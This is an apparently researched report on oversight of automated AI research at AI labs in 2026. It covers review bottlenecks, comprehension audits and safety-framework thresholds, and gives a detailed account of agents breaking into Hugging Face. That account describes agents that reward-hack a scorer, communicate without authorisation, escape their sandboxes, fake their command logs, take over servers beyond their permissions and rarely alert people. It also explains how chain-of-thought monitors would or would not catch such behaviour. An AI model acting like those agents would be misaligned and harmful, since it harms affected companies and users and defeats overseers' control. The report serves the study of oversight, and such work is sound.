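OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time, so for each eight-hour day a person worked, agents ran for about 25 hours in total, many of them at the same time. Before June, agents' total hours were lower than people's. The measure counts running time regardless of whether the work produces a useful result.

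The median researcher's agent use was worth more than $600 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and use at the 90th percentile was worth more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who maintain its computers. Even so, the gap suggests that some people direct far more agent work than others, and they probably have less attention for each piece of it.

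OpenAI also measured how often people intervened. Software sorted tasks by how long they would take a person and classified whether the agent had succeeded. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. The figure excludes tasks whose outcome the software could not determine, and it does not distinguish interventions that prevented a serious mistake from those that only clarified the request.

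Anthropic likewise reports that its staff correct or take over from Claude less often than they did a year ago, even on the hardest tasks. This decline is good if Claude is making fewer mistakes, but it would also occur if staff had stopped checking Claude's work.

Researchers at OpenAI are asking one another for help less often too. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. An Anthropic employee said that small favours between colleagues create "a little mutual awareness", which disappears when Claude does the favour instead. Informal oversight may disappear with it, since a colleague who helps with a script may also notice that the experiment makes no sense.

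### What people still decide

At OpenAI, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In July 2026, for example, they paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in. Agents there do little high-level planning. At Anthropic, people decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Consistent with this, Globaia reports that METR found that the speed-up at Anthropic comes mainly from AI that assists researchers, and that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

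Within these limits, people are becoming less involved in the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites figures from August 2026 in which Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research and development, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. The paper also cites Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who wrote in July that Anthropic had reached a stage where people manage software development only by exception. Cherny said the company was approaching the next stage, in which Claude itself starts most of the agents.

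This is a move from approval before action towards bounded autonomy. A person may still approve the final result, but can do so without understanding it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

### Why review becomes the bottleneck

When one part of a job speeds up, the other parts take up more of the time that remains. Computer scientists call the resulting limit Amdahl's law:

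$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here *p* is the share of the work that gets faster and *s* is how many times faster it gets. For example, a team might spend 80% of its time writing code and 20% reviewing it. If agents make the writing eight times faster, the whole job becomes only 3.3 times faster, and review then takes up two thirds of the time. Even if writing took no time, the whole job would be only five times faster.

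Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck. The company can hire more reviewers, slow the agents down, let AI do more of the reviewing, or review less carefully, which is the easiest of these to do without anyone noticing.

Bodkin and colleagues used public records to compare the code changes that open-source AI projects accepted in early 2024 with those accepted up to June 2026. By the end, the median regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code. When a change showed no detectable use of AI, another person still reviewed it about 80% of the time, as before. But reviewers wrote only 46% as many comments per thousand lines as in 2024, and only 36% as many when contributors had used AI. For accounts that submit changes in bulk with automated tools, the share of changes that anyone reviewed fell below 30%.

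Comments are an imperfect sign of attention, because a reviewer may read carefully and find nothing to say, and longer code lowers the comment rate even if reviewers spend as much time as before. Open-source projects also differ from company laboratories. Still, the decline is what one would expect if people had more code to read and no more time to read it.

At Anthropic, a version of Claude reviews every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before it is merged. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's public website, before they reached users.

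Catching a third of the bugs that experienced engineers missed is useful, but the other two thirds would still have got through. The test also covered only bugs that had already caused a visible incident. Anthropic says its engineers wrote the code in this test, but Claude now writes most new code, and a reviewer built on Claude may overlook the same errors that Claude makes when writing it.

### The oversight gap

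*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. It distinguishes both from oversight capacity, which is how much oversight an organisation could achieve with its staff, knowledge and tools. An organisation can leave capacity unused because review takes time and money.

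For example, a laboratory might make 1,000 changes a week that deserve close review. Its staff have time to review 700 but review only 500, leaving a gap of 500 unreviewed changes. Agents then double the number of such changes to 2,000. Better tools give the staff time to review 1,200, and they review 900. The laboratory now reviews almost twice as many changes as before, but the gap has grown to 1,100.

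Automation can also narrow the gap. It frees researchers from routine work, and agents leave much fuller records than people do. A company can monitor an agent constantly, while employees would not accept the same monitoring. Capable agents may also make fewer mistakes. But agents produce more work to check, their results may be harder to understand, and researchers may lose their skills, as Bainbridge's plant operators did. If progress speeds up, each decision may matter more.

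Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, ten of which relate to oversight. The other four mainly track how much research AI does and how fast AI improves: scores on research tasks, gains in computing efficiency, how a company divides its computing power, and how much of its budget goes to computing instead of staff.

| Metric | What a company would record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight retrospectives | How often AI's work turns out to have defects, sorted by how much oversight it had | The gap itself |
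| Red-teaming of oversight | How often existing checks catch an AI system that has orders to sabotage research | Capacity |
| Researchers' time | Hours that people spend on checking | Oversight achieved |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | How AI shapes choices such as which model to train, and who checks it | Oversight needed and achieved |
| Subversion incidents | Real cases of AI systems sabotaging work or hiding misbehaviour | Oversight needed |
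| Misalignment tests | How readily models deceive, sabotage or game their tasks | Oversight needed |
| Permission lists | What agents may do without human approval | Oversight needed |
| Human and AI teams | Whether people improve on what AI does alone | Oversight needed |
| Number of researchers | How many there are, how senior and how productive | Capacity and oversight achieved |
| Staff surveys | How much AI helps people with oversight | Capacity |

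None of these metrics works well alone. A model that recognises a misalignment test may behave better during the test than during real work. Red-teaming measures whether the checks would catch sabotage but not whether an agent would attempt it. The retrospectives come closest to measuring the gap, but they take the most effort and include only defects that people have already found. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest reading the metrics together. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work become more common, the company has reason to worry.

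Most of the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI have published measure how much agents do and how well they do it. Both companies also report human interventions, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can intervene because a result looks wrong without understanding the code that produced it. They also note that neither company has said at what value of any of these figures it would slow down.

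### Comprehension audits

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed a comprehension audit, which would test people's understanding directly, much like the oral examination for a doctorate. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change in how a model is trained, and question the people who directed it and accepted the result. Those people would answer for all of it, including the parts that agents wrote.

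The audit works as follows:

1. The auditors study the code, the results and the records without telling the team.
2. They call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to cram.
3. For up to about 90 minutes, the team explains its work. Members can use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions.
4. The auditors award a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and the team can appeal.

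The team must deeply understand how the work is designed, how the software behaves and why they made their main decisions, and be familiar with the findings and their analysis. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because nobody in the field can fully do that. The knowledge can be spread across the team, as long as at least one member can answer each important question. A team that changed which documents a model trains on, and can say only that Claude suggested it and the score went up, would probably not meet this standard.

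After a failure, the team stops developing that piece of work, and the company can't release any system that depends on it, even for internal use, until the team has filled the gap in its knowledge. If failures recur, the whole unit loses permission to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. The company doesn't punish individuals, since fear for their jobs would give them a reason to bluff.

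Auditors can examine only a small sample. If a fraction *f* of all work would fail and the auditors choose *n* pieces at random, the chance that they find at least one failure is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

Seventeen audits would have a 99% chance of revealing a problem if a quarter of the work would fail, but only a 58% chance if 5% would fail. Audits are therefore better at detecting a general loss of understanding than at finding one dangerous change.

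No AI company has tried these audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits over about three months, which would take auditors about 1,000 hours and the company's staff about 150, not counting the time to train the auditors and give them access. That amount of time looks modest for a large laboratory. Finding qualified auditors who don't depend on the company for money or access would be harder. A team can also understand its work perfectly and still be wrong about whether it is safe. The audits would add a definite point at which work stops, which the published figures lack.

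### Oversight through summaries

If agents become much more numerous, even well-trained people will see only a small part of what they do. The preprint *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) considers a hypothetical 10,000 agents that each write about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Together they would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would get through about 100 million words a day. The agents would therefore write roughly 10,000 times as much as the people could read.

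The usual answer is to have AI summarise the work, but closing this gap would require summaries that reduce a 100,000-word book to ten words, a ratio of 10,000 to one. Lermen projects that the ratio would reach about a million to one by September 2030 if the number of agents grew with the world's AI computing power, which the preprint assumes doubles every seven months.

According to more recent estimates in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a November 2026 list of the research group's publications, computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, slower than Lermen assumed. But the capacity to run agents, which matters more for how much agents write, grew 4.6 times, faster than Lermen assumed.

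A summary that short omits nearly everything, so people depend on whatever selects its contents. Lermen gives several reasons to distrust that selection. Some researchers are developing models that reason in a form people can't read, and an agent seeking efficiency might adopt such a method itself. Readers also grow complacent. And the summariser has to be an AI system that people can trust, which alignment research has not yet produced.

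The estimate exaggerates how much people need to read. Much of what agents write is repetitive or leads nowhere, and the head of any large laboratory already relies on summaries. A person can also check the summary against randomly chosen records, as the reviewers in the earlier example did with unflagged pages. This would catch a summariser that is often wrong, but would probably miss one that is accurate about almost everything and omits the one experiment that matters.

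### What could slow the loop

Lermen also argues that recursive self-improvement could make progress very fast. But according to the preprint, slow experiments, limited data, a shortage of hardware, and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas could prevent this. Slower progress would give people more time to notice mistakes in one generation of AI before it helps to build the next.

There is evidence for such bottlenecks. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time, and says that computing power may limit progress more as other obstacles are removed. Human judgement may be another limit. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees.

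But the bottlenecks don't seem to be strict. Kwa says that if coding once took half of researchers' time and other work held it back completely, the amount of code could at most have doubled. It rose eightfold, although some of the extra code may be worth little. Kwa adds that AI companies' computing power roughly triples each year, which would keep research accelerating even if computing power were the main limit. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from trying something at a larger scale, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well.

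Even if research slows down, agents can write far more than people can read. A shortage of computing power would reduce their output only if it also limited the number of agents or left them waiting for experiments to finish. Those limits may not last long, since OpenAI's researchers moved computing power to other models when the company restricted one model.

Human review is one of the bottlenecks that slow the research, but it also gives people time to find mistakes. A company that removes review to keep up with competitors loses that chance to catch mistakes.

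## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. No person told them to, and OpenAI found out only nine days after they first got in. OpenAI had software that could have read the agents' reasoning as they worked, but had not switched it on for these tests.

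The agents were taking ExploitGym, a collection of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel, and each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model available to customers, but some of its usual safeguards were switched off for these agents.

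### How the break-in unfolded

An agent left the first unauthorised message on 12 May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). During a training run, the agent needed a file that it couldn't reach. It guessed that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, and left a note asking for it on a server that OpenAI provided for installing software. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet through the server, partly by using tips from the board.

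On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the server, and on 4 July their heavy use crashed it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which also wiped the board, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. A day later agents were back on the internet and had started a new board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the research model went through training while the first board existed, so it may have picked up the habit then, and wiping the messages would not have removed it.

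The agents got into Hugging Face on 11 July by combining previously unknown software flaws with login credentials that users had left exposed online. Over the next two days they ran commands on 41 of its servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took some private data. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July.

Most of the agents had stopped by then. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, shut down at the same time. Outside investigators suspect that some external process ended these runs but don't know which one. The shutdown can't have been a response to the attack, because OpenAI did not yet know the attack was happening, a point that Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the main findings.

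Meanwhile, other agents turned to OpenAI's own network. On 19 July, some gained full administrator rights over a research cluster, and OpenAI began investigating after a security alert about unusual account activity. The same day, agents running on a different internal model made themselves administrators using material that earlier agents had left behind, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in and informed Hugging Face on 20 July, then told the public on 21 July.

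The best account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff members wrote with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

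The agents were surprisingly well organised. One of them handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents adopted rules for claiming work and vetoing plans, though they didn't always follow them. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Agents with little of their computing budget left volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results would help the others. An overseer who assumed each agent was pursuing only its own task would have misread much of this behaviour.

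### Why the agents did it

OpenAI names four causes: reward hacking, tasks that the agents could not solve, unauthorised communication, and agents that took over one another's goals.

In each ExploitGym task, an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and bring back a piece of text, called a flag, as proof. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, writes that the agents developed a universal cheat within four hours. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they set out to fool that check.

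OpenAI says the agents' search for solutions online was a primary driver of the break-in. METR puts more weight on their interest in how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' attempts, so most showed both. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent got its flag, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had, and the break-in did not raise their scores.

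Training had rewarded similar behaviour. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and received a high reward. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

The unsolvable tasks gave agents a reason to keep looking for other routes. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22% of the 898-task test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken in the intended way. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them reason, the more likely they were to join the board. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it.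 We should continue."

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a similar but much smaller incident. A configuration error had made one of its cybersecurity tests impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Impossible tasks therefore seem to be a general hazard for persistent agents. Developers can reduce this hazard by checking that tasks can be solved or by rewarding agents for reporting broken ones.

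The communication seems to have grown out of OpenAI's own training, which teaches models to delegate work to other agents through an official tool. OpenAI believes the models carried this over to settings where it had not provided the tool. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

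Once agents were in contact, they influenced one another's decisions. In one case, an agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as permission and went ahead, although neither agent had the right to authorise the attack. It is hard to tell from the incident alone how far this influence went, because most of the agents were copies of one model and many had impossible tasks, so some might have started cheating without encouragement.

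### The agents that refused

Some agents refused to take part. One saw what the others were doing to Hugging Face and reasoned, "clearly unethical. We won't." Another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because it would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the agent that proposed it complied. OpenAI also found that a few agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

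But few agents refused. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined in. Many had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, so they hadn't misunderstood the rules.

None of the agents whose records METR searched tried to alert a person. Between three and six considered it. Some decided it was not their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone: "We can notify? No user." Developers could easily give agents a channel for such reports, but they would probably also have to train agents to use it, since so few considered giving a warning.

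### The chances to stop it

The break-in began 60 days after the first note. During that time, staff at OpenAI noticed part of the problem on three occasions.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did | Time left before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | The team that saw it did not get the warning to the leaders of the July response | About six weeks |
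| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run that used the server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop | Two weeks |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of the server | Staff took the server offline, fixed the known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July | Six days |

The overseers therefore had enough time. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, they lacked understanding, and the people with the most authority also lacked information. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but OpenAI says that on 5 July the board's existence and significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. They treated the episode as a server fault, repaired the server and restarted the tests without establishing why the agents had attacked it. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of the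 early signs should have prompted a faster response.

No automated system made up for these lapses. OpenAI already monitored the chain of thought in many of its training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations.

OpenAI had also left out safeguards that protect customers. It had a good reason to omit some of them, because a filter that blocks hacking would prevent a test from measuring how well a model can hack. Other safeguards might have been compatible with the test. After the incident, OpenAI ran the models with the instructions and software from its products, and their tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also has an "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record that OpenAI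 tested.

OpenAI responded faster on 19 July than it had in May and June, but still too slowly to stop the agents from gaining further access. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. At 14:43, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents were reading 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. By 16:00 they had taken control of one of the machines underneath their sandbox.

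### What the monitors would have caught

OpenAI later tested whether its monitors would have detected the attack. It concluded that the chain-of-thought monitoring it had in August would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

A day would have been plenty of time to stop the runs. However, OpenAI carried out the test itself, after improving its monitoring tools during the investigation to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. Monitors tuned this way may miss a different attack. Alerts also help only if people act on them. The responders on 27 June received an alert, traced it to the right evaluation, and still let the run continue, so OpenAI's new rules on what people must do after an alert may matter as much as the monitors.

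### OpenAI's new rules

In August, OpenAI began requiring chain-of-thought monitoring during evaluations and reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. The rule applies whenever the model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the more capable Astra models, it also covers all other work with tools.

When a monitor raises an alert, the procedure is as follows:

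1. The system notifies security and research staff, with a target of 30 minutes.
2. If the alert is severe, for example because an agent has crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages staff at any hour.
3. The staff may end the experiment at once.
4. If they can't establish within 30 minutes of the page that it is a false alarm, they must pause the activity.

OpenAI is also building a system that ends an evaluation if nobody responds to the alert, and it wants severe problems to eventually trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

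Under the 30-minute rule, a run with a severe alert must now pause unless somebody can show that nothing is wrong, whereas in June a run continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. If the same deadline had applied to the alert on 19 July, the runs would have stopped about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

If both the notification and the decision take the full 30 minutes, a run pauses about an hour after the monitor flags it. That is fast enough to stop an attack like this one at an early stage, because more than two days passed between the first message on the new board and the breach. But it is too slow for some steps. Hugging Face's server first leaked confidential data at 04:38 on 11 July, and the agents had posted working credentials on their board by 05:04, 26 minutes later. The rule therefore depends on monitors that catch the early signs, and Bainbridge's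 argument for automatic shutdown applies to the fastest steps.

The power to restart matters too. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, only two days after it found that agents had taken over the server. It now decides case by case whether work on a model may resume, and sets conditions on network access, monitoring and review. In August it was still settling who has the final say on pausing work, isolating systems and approving a restart.

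OpenAI had difficulty stopping the research model completely, which requires knowing where every copy is running. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work with the model's family and locked away the weights, the files that contain the trained models. Six days later it found and shut down one more version.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and alignment work. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. In remarks quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, chief executive Sam Altman said the company had shifted a lot of computing power to alignment research and monitoring.

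OpenAI had paused work because of strange model behaviour before. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published the day before it disclosed the break-in, describes how the company withdrew staff access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that testing had not predicted. OpenAI restored limited access after it added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more control. So OpenAI was able and willing to stop a model when the right people understood that something was wrong.

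### The limits of reading a model's reasoning

OpenAI's new rules rely heavily on chains of thought, which were unusually revealing in this case. The agents wrote openly about cheating, stolen credentials and their doubts about whether the attack was ethical.

At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed an interest in tampering with the record of their actions, because they thought the scorer would read it. Some found a way to make the record show one command while a different one ran. METR found faked commands in about 7% of the records, and all of these commands were small tests. In its search, METR found no agent that tried to falsify its chain of thought.

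OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's discovery of faked commands in the records that OpenAI supplied. Even if the monitors use better records, the finding shows the risk of relying on a log that an agent can alter.

The agents' reasoning may have been honest because OpenAI tries not to reward or punish what a model writes in its chain of thought. If training penalised suspicious reasoning, a model might learn to leave it out and behave just as badly. But OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally trained on some models' chains of thought, and investigated the effects. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about releasing those models. The reviewer still saw a small chance, perhaps 3%, that the training had taught them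 not to mention goals such as seeking power, in which case reading their chains of thought would not reveal the problem.

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews and divides oversight into audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after an incident. A model that hides its reasoning would weaken all three.

One of the outside investigators writes in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one. Investigators would have had far less to learn from if the agents had reasoned less openly.

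### The outside investigation

OpenAI said little at first about how the break-in happened. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that the company had promised a technical report, with oversight from its board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They were due to stay for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data each time. The roughly 285 records they had on their second visit covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. On their third visit they had about 1,300 records, and they tested how complete these were by picking 100 messages from the board at random. They traced 93 of the messages to the exact action that had sent them, and all but one to a particular agent.

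OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions, their reasoning and their actions. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from 7 July onwards. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and remedies were effective. The investigators also couldn't run the research model to see how it would behave in other situations.

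OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they mark.

The volume of material was the biggest problem. Many records contained millions of tokens. If a typical record had 5 million tokens, or about 3.75 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 160 working years to read all the records. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

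These agents made mistakes, and the investigators took some time to notice several of them. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Others tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent in the attack had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine test, and the agent analysing the record did not clearly describe this as deceptive. METR found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol lied in its analysis, but can't rule that out. As with Anthropic's monitors, a model from another developer would have been a more independent check.

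Some readers on LessWrong argued that the report's method would fail catastrophically against a model seriously trying to deceive its investigators. They have a point, though the conclusions about how many agents took part and what they sent are fairly safe, because the investigators could check them against the messages. Findings that something did not happen, such as the absence of serious attempts to deceive people, depend much more on the honesty and competence of the analysing agents.

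Readers also questioned whether an investigation with so many limits could be independent. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It stands by its conclusions but says that wanting good relations with AI companies, and not wanting to discourage them from inviting outsiders in future, affected some decisions during drafting and editing.

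Defenders replied that OpenAI had let the team return twice when its first access proved too limited. METR itself praises OpenAI for setting an excellent precedent by sharing over a thousand unedited records while the company's own investigation was still under way. It adds that nobody could have done such an investigation in the time available without the help of AI. The published findings also include much that embarrasses OpenAI, which makes it unlikely that the company controlled the conclusions, although it did control the questions.

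The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has asked for future investigations to include searches of training data for similar incidents, and experiments that remove parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR could do neither here, so the explanation of how training contributed comes from OpenAI alone.

The decisions of OpenAI's staff have had even less outside scrutiny. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models or the employees. OpenAI quoted some of the models' reasoning in its accompanying blog post, but it did not explain why on-call staff thought the run on 27 June could continue. METR's seven questions did not cover that decision, and in late August OpenAI was still reviewing how its staff had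 handled the early warnings.

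## Company thresholds for AI that can do AI research

OpenAI wrote its rules for pausing and restarting work after the July break-in revealed the need for them. Safety frameworks are meant to settle such questions in advance. A company names a level of capability that would make a model dangerous, tests its models for that capability, and promises certain safeguards once a model reaches that level. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) each have a framework that sets separate levels for different dangers, including automated AI research. The frameworks are voluntary, though according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

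OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until it has safeguards against severe harm, and a model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra models might be Critical for cyberattacks. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had kept many Astra workloads paused until they met a stricter security standard. Its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work uses. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after its leaders judged the safeguards sufficient.

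So a threshold can change what a company does. But hacking ability is fairly easy to demonstrate, and the thresholds for AI research are harder to test because they mostly concern the pace of a whole company's work. In one of OpenAI's hacking tests, Astra took 41 hours to find and exploit unknown flaws in the official release of a widely used browser.

### Where each company draws the line

The table covers the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's April 2025 framework, and the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*.

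| Company and level | Threshold for AI research | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Outside review of any heavily redacted risk report, and a delay in some circumstances |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Safeguards before release |
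| OpenAI, Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or new generations of models arrive in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months | Safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has substantially sped up AI progress compared with historical rates | A safety case (a detailed argument that the risks are under control) before release or large-scale internal use |
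| Google DeepMind, automation | A model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | The same, with stronger security |

In the first version of its policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic now recommends that any developer whose models pass the research threshold make a strong argument that nobody, including thieves, its own staff and its chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting this standard alone.

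Anthropic commits to delaying its work if it clearly leads all its competitors, or if every competitor with similar capabilities has strong safeguards that Anthropic has yet to match. Neither commitment applies if even one such competitor lacks strong safeguards, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in other cases.

Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic replies that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful ones lose their influence. This is a serious argument, but it also means that Anthropic dropped the promise for the situation in which keeping it would have required the greatest sacrifice.

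### What the companies found in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic still used an older threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but said this was getting harder to establish with confidence and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore treated the model as if it might have crossed the threshold, and published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

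The current threshold has been no easier to apply. In August, Anthropic said publicly that it had not yet reached a doubling, but was less sure in private.

OpenAI's most recent detailed results are in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes five tests of AI self-improvement. The most realistic uses 41 bugs from OpenAI's own experiments that took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05% (32 of 41), which OpenAI says is below the score it treats as a sign of High capability.

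In the other tests, a model must write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware, speed up the training of a small language model, improve an existing open model within five hours, and solve data-science competition problems. The score in the training test is the fraction of training time saved. The best human solution scores 72%, which would shorten a 100-minute run to about 28 minutes. Astra did better than its predecessor, but OpenAI points out that success on such a small run doesn't show that a model could design and operate a full-scale one.

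These five tests measure what Astra can do by itself on a set task. None of them directly measures how much a model helps researchers, which is what the High threshold is about. A model could fail on a quarter of the hardest bugs and still be more useful to a researcher than a human assistant. According to the AI Lab Watch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the High threshold is low enough that models below it are not frightening in this respect. This is reassuring only if OpenAI can tell when a model has crossed the threshold.

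Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro, which it released in November 2025, had reached neither of its research levels.

### A fivefold speed-up in numbers

Anthropic's policy contains a worked example of a doubling. Suppose that in a normal year a company trains its models with three times as much computing power and also uses that power three times as efficiently. Its "effective" computing power grows ninefold. At double the pace, two such years fit into one, and the growth is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. More generally, if progress runs *s* times as fast as normal for *t* years, the growth is

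$$G = 9^{s \times t}$$

| Pace | Growth in three months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.7 times | 9 times |
| Double (Anthropic's threshold) | 3 times | 81 times |
| Fivefold (OpenAI's Critical threshold) | 16 times | 59,049 times |

No company could buy chips fast enough to reach the last figure, but OpenAI's threshold requires the pace to last only several months.

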